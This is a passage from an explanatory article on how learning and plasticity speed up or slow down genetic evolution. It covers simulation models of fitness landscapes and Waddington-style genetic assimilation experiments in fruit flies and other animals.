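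On the bell-shaped peak, however, such a fitness penalty doesn't easily make learning speed evolution up instead of slowing it down. Suppose that each unit of distance learned reduces log fitness by a fixed amount a. At distance x, learning speeds evolution up only if a exceeds 3x/2σ², but organisms there do better not to learn once a exceeds half that, 3x/4σ².

Learning also takes time, and an animal has to survive and feed itself in the meantime. Paenke and colleagues compared fitness that depends only on the end result of learning with fitness that accumulates throughout life. If all genotypes have a learning curve of the same shape, counting the whole life can change how much learning speeds up or slows down evolution, but never which of the two it does. Animals that learn slowly at first spend most of their lives close to their inborn level, so learning hides less of the inborn difference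 between them.

The shape of the curve matters more if it varies with the genotype. In another of their simulations, learning eventually tripled every organism's performance, which by itself would leave the speed of evolution unchanged. Evolution sped up when the genetically better organisms did most of their learning early in life, and slowed down when the worse ones did.

### A flat landscape with a spike

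Hinton and Nowlan's fitness landscape is flat except for one spike, so away from the spike there is no selection that learning could hide. Fitness without learning is 1 there, so the ratio of fitness with learning to fitness without it equals fitness with learning, which rises as correct genes replace undecided ones. Paenke and colleagues therefore treat the model as a clear case of a rising ratio.

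At the last step, however, an organism born with the whole network has a fitness of 20 with or without learning, so the ratio of fitness with learning to fitness without it drops from almost 20 to just 1. The weak selection against the last undecided genes is therefore a case of the hiding effect.

Ancel (*Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, 2000) argues that plasticity does not generally speed evolution, and that models in which it does depend on a landscape as extreme as this one. In two different modeling frameworks, she found that the result depended heavily on the fitness function and on where the population started. Even with the spike, learners don't always find the solution quickly. According to Santos and colleagues, if Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had 30 genes and still only 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations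 to find it.

Ancel adds that when plasticity does speed up evolution, it doesn't necessarily raise fitness, so this speedup can't explain why plasticity is common. Selection favors animals that learn because learning helps those animals, whether or not it speeds up later genetic change.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evolving faster. T. J. H. Morgan and colleagues (2020) summarize the theory as showing that plasticity makes a useful phenotype first appear sooner but delays the point at which genes alone produce it. Learning can therefore speed evolution up as measured by how soon animals show a useful behavior, yet slow it down in the same population as measured by how soon they are born with it.

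### Speeding and slowing in the same population

The ratio can also rise on one part of a landscape and fall on another. Paenke and colleagues show this with an S-shaped fitness curve, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In one version, learning moves every organism 0.25 units up the curve, which slows evolution along the whole curve. On the lower half, where the curve gets steeper, organisms further up gain more fitness from the same move, but less in proportion to the fitness they already have. Going from −3 to −2 multiplies fitness by 2.5, from −2 to −1 by 2.3, and from −1 to 0 by 1.9. In general, learning that moves every organism the same distance speeds evolution only where fitness rises faster than exponentially.

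In a second version, better genotypes also learn more. An organism born at x reaches x + e^x by learning, so it gains 0.05 if born at −3 and 1 if born at 0. The ratio now rises until x = 0.14 and then falls. Paenke and colleagues simulated 100 organisms starting near −3. The learners pulled ahead of a population without learning, and their lead peaked in generation 159. The learners reached x = 0.14 in generation 184, and afterward the non-learners began to catch up.

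Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, found the opposite order. Their simulated agents had 50 units of time a day to spend on gathering resources, reproducing or learning. Each agent was born with daily plans copied from its genome. Learners could improve these plans by trial and error, but they passed on only the genome. After 1,500 days, the best individual learners gathered 45 units a day, against 34 for agents that couldn't learn. Yet the best plans in the learners' genomes were worth only 30, so learning had slowed genetic improvement. Over the next 8,500 days, the learners' genomes improved faster, by 12 units against 10 for the non-learners.

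Marriott and Chebib attribute the change to the difficulty of the task. At first an agent could improve by filling its day with more gathering, which was easy to learn. Later it had to search each site more efficiently, which took longer to learn, so a better genome gave an agent a head start. The learners' genomes were still slightly worse at the end. Agents that also learned from one another had equally poor genomes after 1,500 days, and their genetic evolution didn't speed up afterward. Marriott and Chebib suggest that the benefits of social learning far outweighed those of starting with a better genome.

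### How much learning is best

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an intermediate number of guesses gave the perfect genotype its best chance of taking over. Keesing and Stork's 1990 paper, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, reported a similar optimum in a population of 200 networks that classified images of the letters A to E. Each network had 196 inputs, which detected lines of four orientations at 49 positions, and one output for each letter. A genome of 490 bits set the weights at birth by specifying which orientation each output responded to most strongly at each position. Each network then trained on labeled examples. Its chance of reproducing depended on how many letters it classified correctly after training, but its offspring inherited only the genome.

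With 20 training examples per network, the population evolved much better weights at birth than a population without training did. In a given generation, training typically improved a network's score by only about 5%. Most of the later networks' advantage came from selection among their ancestors, because training had revealed which ancestors had weights close to a good solution. A network may classify few letters at birth and still need only small changes to classify nearly all of them. Without training, selection would discard it in favor of one that starts with a higher score but has less room to improve.

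With 500 examples, every network learned all five letters, so all were equally likely to reproduce and the genes stopped improving. Something similar may happen while a single network is being trained, if it can work out answers from context and so doesn't need to store them in its weights. Very little training also gave poor results, presumably because it revealed little about which networks had promising weights.

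Varying the amount of training worked better still. Keesing and Stork gave each network a random number of examples between 0 and 40, so the average was still 20. By their summary, evolution with equal training did twice as well as evolution alone, and evolution with varied training did four times as well. If two networks both classify three letters correctly after 20 examples, but one could already do so at birth, equal training hides the difference. When each sometimes gets only two or three examples, only the network with better genes keeps its score. Animals' opportunities to learn also vary, since some lose a parent early or grow up in a bad season, so learning may hide fewer genetic differences in nature than it does in a model with equal learning. However, Keesing and Stork's landscape had only one peak, and the best amount of training in their experiment is a poor guide to other tasks.

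### Landscapes with several peaks

On a fitness landscape with several peaks, selection can trap a population on a low one, because every small change in its genes reduces its fitness. Learning may help by making the valleys between peaks shallower. Elhanan Borenstein, Isaac Meilijson and Marcus Feldman analyzed this in 2006, treating the population as a single point that moves randomly along a line of genotypes, with a tendency to go uphill. As Paenke and colleagues describe the result, the expected time to escape a peak depends on the drop from that peak to the bottom of the next valley. Several forms of learning reduce this drop, so on average the population reaches the highest peak sooner.

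Paenke and colleagues object that a real population isn't a single point and that genotypes don't lie along a line. Valley depth also can't predict what learning does on a slope without valleys, where their own condition applies. But the two approaches are compatible. If the fitness ratio falls as genotypes get closer to a low peak, learning weakens the selection that holds the population there. The hiding effect, which slows a population's climb toward a higher peak, can therefore also help it leave a lower one.

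Mills and Watson, in *On Crossing Fitness Valleys with the Baldwin Effect*, showed that learning can turn a fitness valley into an upward slope. Their organisms have 20 genes, each 0 or 1. The genotype with 1s at 15 particular positions and 0s elsewhere has a fitness of 10, the genotype with all 1s has a fitness of 100, and every other genotype has a fitness of 1. Each learner makes 1,024 attempts during its life, each time starting from its inherited genotype and changing each gene with a probability of 10%. It always uses the best result it has found so far, and its fitness is the average fitness of those best results over its lifetime.

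Their formula gives the following fitness for genotypes on the direct route between the peaks.

| Number of ones | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (low peak) | 10 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 17 | 1 | 13.0 |
| 18 | 1 | 50 |
| 19 | 1 | 93 |
| 20 (high peak) | 100 | 99 |

A learner that takes the first step off the low peak loses little, because it can usually find that peak again within its lifetime. The step also makes it nine times as likely to hit the high peak in any one attempt. But the margin is narrow, and with 512 attempts instead of 1,024, the first step would lower fitness from 9.9 to 9.1, leaving a shallow valley.

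In simulations with 200 organisms, the learners moved to the high peak in 13.3 generations on average, compared with at least 2,382 without learning. But the learners needed about 2.7 million attempts in total, while the non-learners tested fewer than 500,000 genotypes. Learning reduced the number of generations by adding many more attempts within each one, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of genes. Mills and Watson therefore don't recommend the method to engineers, but they argue that the number of generations is the relevant measure for animals.

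The learners also had to keep the best result they found. When Mills and Watson instead averaged fitness over all attempts, the landscape became only slightly smoother.

Their organisms never lost the ability to learn. If selection had removed that ability once the population settled on a peak, the population could not have used it to cross the next valley. Turning learned settings into inborn ones may therefore leave a population stuck on a mediocre peak if the landscape has several, a risk that is absent when there is only one.

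Plasticity may not always smooth a landscape. Mayley's work found that learning could speed evolution up or slow it down, depending on the fitness penalty for learning and on how much each gene's effect depended on other genes, which is what makes a landscape rugged. *Exploring the costs of phenotypic plasticity for evolvable digital organisms* (2024), a study of simulated creatures, found more peaks with full plasticity than without it for one pair of behaviors, but describes this as only partial evidence.

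### Expected results by landscape and cost

The effects in this table are on the speed of genetic change, not on how well the animals do.

| Landscape | Learning and its cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat with one spike | Each guess costs a little fitness | Faster approach, slower last steps |
| One bell-shaped peak | Everyone closes half the gap at no cost | About four times slower |
| One bell-shaped peak | The same, but those with more to learn pay more | Less slowing, as long as learning is still worthwhile |
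| Any single slope | Everyone loses the same proportion of fitness | No change from the cost itself |
| Any single slope | Everyone loses the same number of fitness points | Faster from the cost itself |
| Two peaks with a valley between them | Very many attempts, with time lost until one succeeds | Much faster crossing, if learners keep what works |
| Any landscape | Learning so easy that everyone ends up equally fit | Selection on the genes stops |

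## Which learned traits become innate, and which stay learned?

A learned trait becomes innate if animals born with it leave more young than those that have to learn it, for long enough that selection replaces the learning. This requires a stable environment, some disadvantage to learning, genes that can produce the learned result, and heritable variation in those genes.

The conditions apply separately to each part of a skill. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* (Livnat, 2017) describes the sand wasp *Ammophila adriaansei*, whose routine for building nests, laying eggs and fetching caterpillars is innate. The routine is rigid: once a wasp has settled how much more food a nest needs, it brings that amount even if an experimenter removes the larva and its food. But the wasp learns its way around the local area, because landmarks differ from place to place,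 whereas the same routine works for every wasp.

### A stable environment

An inborn response must stay correct for many generations to replace a learned one. Suppose that learning lowers fitness by 2%, and that the wrong inborn response halves it. While the inborn response is correct, animals that have it gain about 2% per generation on the learners, so their numbers relative to the learners double in about 34 generations. A single generation in which the response is wrong cancels that gain, so the inborn response spreads only if such generations come less than about once in 34. If the wrong response is fatal, one such generation eliminates every animal that has the inborn response.

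For a learned trait to become innate, the best response has to stay the same, even if other parts of the environment change. Samuel Scheiner and Nicholas Levis, in a chapter of *Phenotypic Plasticity & Evolution* (Pfennig, 2021), consider temperature an unlikely cause of genetic assimilation because it keeps changing in complex ways. A new competitor that arrives and stays is a more likely cause.

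### A cost of learning

Mayley divides the disadvantages of learning into energy used, time lost and mistakes, which range from eating a bad-tasting berry to falling off a cliff. Once every animal in a population can learn the best behavior, selection can favor animals born closer to it only because they use less energy, lose less time or make fewer mistakes while learning it.

Mayley tested this with 100 simulated organisms, each with 20 genes that could be 0 or 1. Fitness was the number of 1s in the phenotype, and learning could change one 0 to a 1. When learning did not reduce fitness, only about 15% of the final population were born with all 20 genes set to 1. Mayley calculated that mutation would produce about that share even if selection did not favor these organisms over those that had to learn the last 1. When learning reduced fitness by half a point, the share rose to 90%, and the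 other 10% were mutated offspring of parents born with all 20.

A system that scores only the final result, as many computer simulations do, has no such cost unless its designer adds one.

Biologists also distinguish costs of plasticity from limits, following a 1998 paper by DeWitt, Sih and Wilson. A cost lowers fitness even in an organism that reaches the best phenotype, while a limit prevents the organism from reaching it. Draghi (2019) explains that costs may allow specialists that commit to one course of development to outcompete plastic generalists. If plasticity has neither costs nor limits, Scheiner and Levis expect organisms to adjust to a new environment without genetic change. If it has a limit but no cost, genes may supply the part of the change that plasticity can't, and the plasticity may remain.

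Plasticity can itself reduce fitness, though this can be hard to detect. *Genomics of Developmental Plasticity in Animals* gives the example of freshwater snails, in which a greater ability to reshape the shell in response to predators goes with slower growth. But Scheiner and Levis conclude that such reductions in fitness are generally rare or small, except in single-celled organisms or under severe stress. They therefore think that limits on plasticity more often explain its loss.

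Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, suggest that selection may already have removed the kinds of plasticity with large fitness penalties, so that biologists now find mostly kinds with small ones. Learning may also have a larger penalty than other kinds of plasticity. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, argues that learning always has some penalty, if only the time it takes.

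### Genes that can produce what learning produces

Evolution changes genes, while learning changes behavior or the brain, and a small change in one may require a huge change in the other. Mayley calls it "neighborhood correlation" when similar phenotypes come from similar genotypes. If a bird can learn to prefer slightly larger seeds, and a small genetic change can shift its inborn preference by the same amount, selection can make the learned preference innate.

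To see what happens without this correlation, Mayley changed how the simulated genes produced a phenotype. If a genotype had an even number of 1s, the phenotype was a copy of it. If the number was odd, the phenotype was a copy with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. With four genes, for example, the genotype 1000 produces the phenotype 0111. Learning needs to change only one digit to reach 1111, but to be born with that phenotype, an organism needs the genotype 1111, which is three mutations away from 1000. With 20 genes, the equivalent distance is 19 mutations.

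In this version, all the organisms learned and gained a point of fitness from it, but the learned result never became innate, whether or not learning carried a fitness penalty. Mayley chose the most extreme case and allowed only one mutation at a time, so the obstacle is probably smaller in most real systems. It is still serious for detailed knowledge, such as an animal's map of its home range, because brains have far more synapses than genomes have genes.

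### Heritable variation

Selection can't make a trait innate unless animals differ genetically in how much learning they need. The standard equation for the response to selection is R = h²S, where S is the difference between the breeding animals' average and the whole population's, h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is the change in the average in the next generation. Suppose young birds take 40 days on average to master a skill, but those that survive to breed took an average of 30. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will take 37 days on average. If the fast learners were fast only because they had more food, the heritability is zero and the average stays at 40.

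Biologists disagree about how often populations lack the necessary variation. Scheiner and Levis write that plasticity can be lost only if non-plastic genotypes appear in the population. In the foreword to the same book, West-Eberhard objects to this if it means waiting for a new mutation. Many genes influence the hormones and other systems that plasticity depends on, so West-Eberhard expects most populations to contain useful variation already. Hinton and Nowlan's model is an exception, because without mutation some of its genes stay undecided forever.

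### When plasticity lasts

Plasticity is useful if individuals meet different conditions that favor different phenotypes, and if a reliable cue indicates which conditions they face. Kopp and Matuszewski (2014), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, describe this part of the theory as fairly well understood.

Suppose that an insect may hatch on either of two plants and needs a different behavior for each. The commoner plant is home to a proportion p of the insects, and a cue such as scent identifies the plant correctly with probability r. An inborn behavior suited to the commoner plant is right with probability p, and a behavior that follows the cue is right with probability r. If the right behavior adds B to fitness and plasticity costs C, plasticity is better when

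r − C/B > p.

If 70% of the insects hatch on the more common plant and plasticity lowers fitness by 5% of the benefit, the cue must be right more than 75% of the time. If 99% hatch there, even a perfect cue can't make up for that loss. A less stable environment therefore favors plasticity only if the cues are good enough. When conditions vary and no cue predicts them, organisms may do better by bet-hedging, as plants do when their seeds germinate in different years so that one drought can't kill them all.

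A cue must also predict the conditions in which the animal will use the trait. Learning is therefore most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay much the same within a lifetime. If conditions change so quickly that what the animal learns is wrong by the time it is used, learning is no better than guessing.

### Lande's model of sudden change

In 2009 the evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande modeled a population that faces a sudden change far outside the usual range. An organism's trait is z = a + bE, where a is the inborn part, the slope b is the organism's plasticity, and E is the environment during development, measured from its old average. Selection happens later, and the best value of the trait equals the environment at that time. Before the change, the best slope is the correlation between the environments at development and selection. If the correlation is 0.25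 and a young animal experiences a temperature four degrees above average, the best forecast for the later temperature is one degree above average.

Now suppose that the average environment jumps by four units and stays there. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Stage | Inborn part (a) | Slope (b) | Plastic part (4b) | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation after the change | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
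| After the fast phase | 0.6 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 4 |
| After the slow phase | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

At first plasticity covers one of the four units, and fitness drops sharply. Plasticity then increases, because genetic differences in slope have much larger effects in an extreme environment. The variance in slope counts 16 times (4²) as much at a distance of four units as at a distance of one. In the illustration, the variance in slope is a quarter of the variance in the inborn part, so the slope contributes four times as much to the response as the inborn part does and covers 2.4 of the remaining three units.

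Once the average trait is right, the slope is too steep, because organisms respond strongly to every small fluctuation around the environment's new average, and most fluctuations fade before selection acts. Selection slowly lowers the slope, and the inborn part of the trait rises to compensate. According to Scheiner and Levis, this takes on the order of 10,000 generations, or 10,000 years for an animal with one generation a year.

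In this model, plasticity returns to the level that suits the usual fluctuations rather than disappearing. In a 2010 version by Luis-Miguel Chevin and Lande, where the environment doesn't fluctuate and being plastic reduces fitness, plasticity disappears, again after about 10,000 generations.

Scheiner and colleagues doubt that environments usually stay stable long enough for plastic traits to become innate. They simulated populations of up to 256 breeding adults, with ten genes for the inborn part of a trait and ten for its plasticity. After a sudden change in the environment, plasticity rose within about 25 generations. It then stayed high if it neither directly reduced fitness nor made development less accurate. Otherwise it declined over hundreds of generations.

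By the model's formula, an organism that reached the new optimum through plasticity alone was at least 39% less likely to survive than one that reached it through inborn genes alone. If the real survival penalty is as small as the field evidence suggests, replacement should take much longer than the model predicts. However, the model assumes a single large initial jump and a smoothly varying trait, so its time scale may not apply to a skill that animals often fail to learn.

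### When learning is cheap

Stone's simulation suggests that a small fitness penalty for having to learn a behavior helps a population adapt quickly, but the behavior then takes longer to become innate. Each generation has 1,000 neural networks, each with 20 inherited weights, that must give the right outputs for 20 inputs. A network learns ten of these input-output pairs during its life, but its fitness depends on all 20. Learning ten usually improves the other ten too, because they all depend on the same weights, an effect Stone calls "free-lunch learning". Errors at birth also reduce fitness, but the formula multiplies them by only 0.05, so a network loses little fitness by having to learn.

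After about 30 generations, networks that had learned ten pairs made almost no errors on the ten they hadn't practiced. When Stone arranged the inputs so that learning one half couldn't help with the other, the networks took about 60 generations to get their error on the unpracticed half below 1, which is still well above zero. Performance at birth also improved, but more slowly than performance after learning. Evolution was also slower when Stone gave each generation a new random set of pairs to learn, as one would expect if assimilation needs a stable task.

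Stone reports, without showing the data, that a higher learning cost slowed the improvement in performance after learning and sped up the improvement at birth. This pattern can't hold for all costs. If the multiplier is 1, only performance at birth counts, which amounts to evolution without learning. In Stone's simulations, evolution without learning produced worse performance at birth than low-cost learning did. A moderate cost may therefore be best for assimilation, since learning has to affect fitness to guide evolution.

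### Partial assimilation

In partial assimilation, selection builds in something that makes learning easier and leaves the rest to experience. The innate part may be a bias toward certain conclusions, a readiness to learn at a certain age, or a tendency to pay attention to certain cues. Mayley gives the example of human language. Evolution could supply a tendency to acquire a structured language and leave the details to learning, but it is hard to imagine genes that specify English, even if English never changed.

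A bias also needs a much less stable environment than a fixed response does. Suppose an animal must learn which of two foods is safe, each trial triples the odds in favor of the right answer, and the animal acts once the odds reach 99 to 1. It needs five trials without a bias. An inborn bias of 9 to 1 reduces that to three if the bias is right and raises it to seven if it is wrong. If every trial is equally burdensome, the bias is worthwhile whenever it is right more than half the time. The inborn response in the earlier example had to be right in about 33 of every 34 generations, because the animal couldn't correct it. Experimenters have bred biases of this kind into fruit flies.

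Goals can become innate in the same way. Turney points out that no animal can aim directly at maximizing its fitness, because it can't tell which actions will do so. Animals instead evolve simpler goals, such as finding sweet and fatty food, and learn how to achieve them. These goals serve an animal well only while it lives in an environment where achieving them increases its fitness.

Assimilation may stop partway for two reasons. The remaining details may vary too much between generations, as the sand wasp's landmarks do, or they may be so easy to learn that selection hardly favors being born with them, like the last switches in Hinton and Nowlan's model. A more stable environment would help the first kind become innate but not the second, which would have to become harder to learn.

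### Predictions

The theory makes the following predictions about organisms. Researchers can test similar ones on transformers, the networks behind current language models.

- A behavior is more likely to become innate the longer the same response stays correct. Hundreds of generations may be enough if learning is very costly, but tens of thousands may be necessary if it is cheap.
- Among equally stable behaviors, those that are slow, dangerous or unreliable to learn become innate first. Skills that the young pick up quickly and accurately from others tend to stay learned.
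- Details that differ between places or generations stay learned if reliable cues reveal them. Without such cues, organisms evolve a fixed compromise or hedge their bets.
- General tendencies that small genetic changes can adjust become innate more easily than detailed content such as a vocabulary or a map.
- Biases, goals and habits of attention become innate under less stable conditions than complete behaviors do.
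- After a sudden, lasting change, plasticity first increases and only later declines, so a population studied too early may seem to be evolving away from innateness.
- Most assimilation is incomplete, because selection weakens as the remaining learning gets cheaper.

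## What have experiments on living organisms shown?

Experiments have shown that a trait can stop depending on its environmental trigger within a few dozen generations if the experimenter selects for it and the population already contains suitable genes. The clearest cases are changes in the wings of fruit flies. Nobody has yet followed a behavior from when every animal had to learn it to when their descendants were born with it, but experimenters have observed parts of that sequence.

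### Crossveinless wings

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, began with a wild strain of fruit flies from Edinburgh. A fruit fly's wing has short crossveins that connect its long veins, and every fly in the strain had them under normal conditions. Waddington heated pupae to 40°C for four hours, roughly a day after they had formed. Of the adults that emerged, 33.8% had one crossvein broken or missing. Biologists call such flies phenocopies, because they look like mutants but owe their appearance to the environment.

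Waddington then bred two lines, an upward line only from flies that had responded to the heat and a downward line only from flies that had not. He heat-shocked every generation. By generation 23, 96.7% of the upward line responded, compared with 13.6% of the downward line.

Selection accounts for slightly less of the change than these figures suggest. In generation 5, Waddington began heating all the pupae at the most sensitive age, and the response jumped in both lines, from 36% to 62% in the upward line and from 18% to 34% in the downward one. The response in the downward line also fell to 6.7% in generation 16, rose to 27% in generation 21 and fell again, which Waddington could not explain. But the gap between the lines widened far more than the change in timing could explain.

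In each generation, Waddington also let some pupae of the upward line develop without heat. None of these flies lacked crossveins until generation 14, when a few did. The share reached 1–2% by generation 16. Waddington bred from the crossveinless flies, selected further among their descendants without heat shock, and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies were crossveinless at 25°C.

The trait no longer depended on the heat shock, but it still depended somewhat on temperature. At 18°C, at least 99% of the flies in all four lines had it, which is odd for a trait that heat had originally induced.

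### How hidden variation explains the result

Hidden, or cryptic, genetic variation consists of genetic differences that have no visible effect under normal conditions. Two flies may carry different numbers of alleles that weaken the crossvein and still both develop a complete one, because canalization masks the difference. Heat disturbs development enough for the difference to show. Selection can then favor flies with more of these alleles, and sexual reproduction combines alleles from different flies. Eventually some flies have so many that the crossvein doesn't form completely even without heat.

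In a simple threshold model, each fly has a score for how strongly its genes weaken the crossvein. The scores follow a bell curve, and flies that score above a threshold lack the crossvein. Heat lowers the threshold. In generation 16, 84.9% of heated flies and about 1.5% of unheated ones were crossveinless, so heat lowered the threshold by about 3.2 standard deviations. If this shift and the spread of scores stayed the same throughout, the model gives the following percentages.

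| Flies | Crossveinless with heat | Crossveinless without heat |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain | 33.8% (observed) | 0.015%, or one in 7,000 (calculated) |
| Generation 16 | 84.9% (observed) | 1–2% (observed) |
| Generation 23 | 96.7% (observed) | 9% (calculated) |

The calculation is rough, partly because the timing of the shock changed, but it suggests that heat helped by making the trait common enough to select. A third of the heated flies showed it, whereas a breeder would have had to examine thousands of unheated flies to find one to breed from.

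It also suggests why selecting only among heated flies would not have completed the process. Once 97% of heated flies respond, a breeder who selects for the response rejects only 3%, and flies that still need the heat are kept as often as those that don't. Waddington got much further by breeding from flies that developed the trait without heat. In nature, selection could do the same only if needing the trigger were a disadvantage.

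Waddington considered whether the heat had instead caused new mutations. The lines differed in many genes on several chromosomes, so several mutations would have been needed. The population was also so large that each mutation would have had to occur in many flies at once to become common in so few generations. Nothing suggests that missing crossveins help a fly survive heat. Waddington picked them from several deformities that the shock produced, and he expected that selection for another would have worked as well.

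*C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation* (Nanjundiah, 2010) describes a variant of the experiment that is even harder to explain by direct inheritance of the acquired trait. Waddington divided the offspring of each pair into two groups and shocked only one. He identified the families whose shocked members responded most strongly, then bred from their unshocked brothers and sisters. The trait still came to appear without the shock, although no fly in the breeding line had ever been shocked. Cattle breeders use the same principle when they choose a bull because its sisters give a lot of milk.

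### Bithorax flies

In an experiment published in 1956, Waddington selected for a much larger change. Exposing fly embryos to ether vapor sometimes produces the bithorax phenotype, in which the third segment of the thorax develops like the second and the halteres, a pair of small balancing organs, grow into something like a second pair of wings. *Tinkering and the Origins of Heritable Anatomical Variation in Vertebrates* (Bard, 2018) reports that after 25 generations of ether and selection, Waddington had four-winged flies that bred true without ether. Nanjundiah adds that the dose needed to produce the effect had fallen from generation to generation, and that the four-winged flies could no longer fly. Waddington was selecting for a trait that did not benefit the flies.

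The genetics were less straightforward than in the crossveinless flies. In *The genetic basis of the ‘Assimilated Bithorax’ stock* (1957), Waddington traced the trait partly to genes on all the chromosomes and partly to a condition on the X chromosome that acts through the mother. That condition may have been present at a very low frequency from the start, but he accepted that it may have arisen by mutation during the experiment.

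A 1996 repeat of the ether experiment gave direct evidence that selection acted on variation that existed before the treatment. Over eight generations of selection, the proportion of flies that responded to ether rose from 13% to 45%. Before any ether was applied, 39% of the population's chromosomes already carried one DNA variant in *Ultrabithorax*, a gene that controls the identity of this segment. Selection for the response raised that figure to 87%, while selection for resistance to ether lowered it to 11%. Variants at three unrelated genes hardly changed in frequency.

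The physiologist Denis Noble argues in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* that biologists should regard Waddington as a Lamarckian, because his experiments led a population to inherit a trait that its ancestors had acquired. But Noble also thinks that all the necessary alleles were probably present at the start and only had to be brought together. He quotes Waddington's report that the experiments had failed in inbred lines, which have little genetic variation. The evidence counts against Lamarckian inheritance in the usual sense, because direct copying of an acquired change should work in inbred flies too, and should not work through siblings that were never exposed to the shock.

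### Old alleles or new mutations

Modern sequencing allowed researchers to re-examine where the variation came from. Genes to Genomes reports that in 2017 Laura Fanti, Lucia Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure and found that new mutations can also drive the effect. Some of these mutations were insertions of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move to new places in the genome. Heat had apparently caused them to move.

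In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (2025), Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues tested this explanation on another wing defect, extra veins. They used four inbred lines and a mixed population descended from all four. In each generation they heated pupae to 40°C for four hours and bred from the flies that developed extra veins. They also selected for extra veins in flies they never heated, a comparison missing from Waddington's main crossveinless experiment.

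In the mixed population, the trait persisted without heat from the eighth generation, and further selection without heat eventually gave every fly extra veins. In a second run with strong selection from the start, almost all heated flies had the trait after three generations. Of the four inbred lines, D907 assimilated the trait after eight generations, D208 never did, and the other two died out after three generations of heat.

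D907's success was surprising because inbreeding should have removed most of its variation. Sabarís and colleagues found that it had 3.9 times as much variation as D208. At the start, 30% of its copies of one chromosome carried an inversion, a long segment turned back to front. Normal and inverted segments rarely exchange DNA, so the two versions had stayed distinct despite the inbreeding. Selection for extra veins eliminated the inverted version. The normal one carried an old transposable element in a gene called *Cad96Ca*, and this element probably reduces the gene's activity. When the team reduced *Cad96Ca* activity by other means, flies grew extra veins in similar places.

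The same insertion became more common in the mixed population, where the extra veins were more extensive and several other genes also contributed to them. The assimilated flies had no more new insertions than the others. No new insertion had reached a frequency of 50%, and the few above 10% were not in genes that could explain the veins. Sabarís and colleagues therefore attribute assimilation to selection on regulatory alleles (variants that change how active a gene is) that were present before the first heat shock. They found no evidence that stress had created the variation.

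This doesn't show that Fanti and colleagues were wrong about the traits they studied. Sabarís and colleagues can't rule out many very rare insertions with small effects. They also can't rule out some epigenetic inheritance (inherited changes in gene activity without changes in DNA sequence) in the mixed population, and they ran the D907 experiment only once. But D208 received the heat too, so its failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that heat supplies whatever variation is needed.

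Selection without heat also produced extra veins, both in D907 and in the mixed population, which complicates the case for the Baldwin effect. In D907 it changed the activity of the same genes, and Sabarís and colleagues call the environment irrelevant in that case. A few D907 flies already had extra veins at normal temperatures, so selection could act on the trait without heat. In the mixed population, however, some of the selected alleles differed depending on whether the flies had been heated. Plasticity matters most when the useful genes have no visible effect without it, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

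Assimilated genes can also be harmful. In a similar experiment on "dumpy" wings, another defect induced by heat, the trait appeared without heat in generation 25. It required an allele that kills any fly with two copies.

### Selecting for more or less plasticity

Yuichiro Suzuki and Frederik Nijhout showed in *Evolution of a Polyphenism by Genetic Accommodation* (2006) that selection can increase plasticity as well as reduce it. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars are normally green, but a mutant strain is black. A heat shock at a sensitive stage turns some black caterpillars partly or wholly green. Suzuki and Nijhout bred one line from the caterpillars that changed most and another from those that changed least.

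After 13 generations, color in the first line had come to depend reliably on temperature. Its caterpillars were black at 20°C and green when raised at about 28°C or above, without any heat shock. The second line stayed black even after a heat shock. Changes in a hormone that affects color caused the difference.

Only the second line resembles genetic assimilation, because it lost its response to the environment, although it became fixed for the original black rather than the induced green. The first line is an example of genetic accommodation, West-Eberhard's broader category. Both lines came from the same stock, so whether a population loses its plasticity under a new condition depends on which animals reproduce, not on exposure alone.

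In these experiments on flies and caterpillars, the induced trait was useful only because the experimenter had selected for it. An example closer to natural adaptation comes from the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis remanei*. Worms exposed to mild heat when young are better at surviving a severe heat shock later. In *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, Gowri and Monteiro (2021) describe an experiment in which worms selected for survival over ten generations could withstand the severe shock without the earlier exposure. The adjustment had become part of the worms' normal development, though it was physiological rather than learned.

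### Do flies have the variation that learning would need?

Flies vary genetically in their behavior, and selection can change their innate preferences quickly. Bard describes an experiment in which William Rice and George Salt sorted newly emerged flies by whether they went toward light or darkness, whether they went up or down, and which of two chemical smells they went toward. After about 35 generations of breeding flies with others that had made the same choices, the flies formed two populations that had opposite preferences and no longer interbred.

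*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) measured genetic variation in learning ability and untrained odor preferences in 12 inbred lines from a Swiss population. The researchers paired one of two odors with mechanical shaking, then let the flies choose between them. Depending on the line, between 73% and 83% of flies avoided the odor paired with shaking. The differences between lines were mostly additive, the kind that responds well to selection, and so were the differences in untrained preferences.

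They found no genetic correlation between learning ability and the untrained preferences, which suggests that the two can evolve at least partly independently. This evidence is weak, however, because with only 12 lines a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

A separate question is whether learning hides such differences from selection. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) tested 64 flies from each of 88 wild-type genotypes. Half of the flies received a mild foot shock whenever they entered the green arm of a Y-shaped maze, and the other half could wander freely. The shocked flies spent 23.3% of their time on green, compared with 29.9% for the others. Genetically identical flies varied more in their behavior when they had to learn, and the pattern of this variation differed more between genotypes than it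 did for innate color preference.

Learning therefore doesn't always make animals behave alike. But Manna and colleagues removed differences in average and spread before comparing the shapes of the distributions, and they didn't measure reproduction. Selection acts mainly through differences in average fitness, so their result doesn't contradict the hiding effect.

### Innate preferences in flies that can learn

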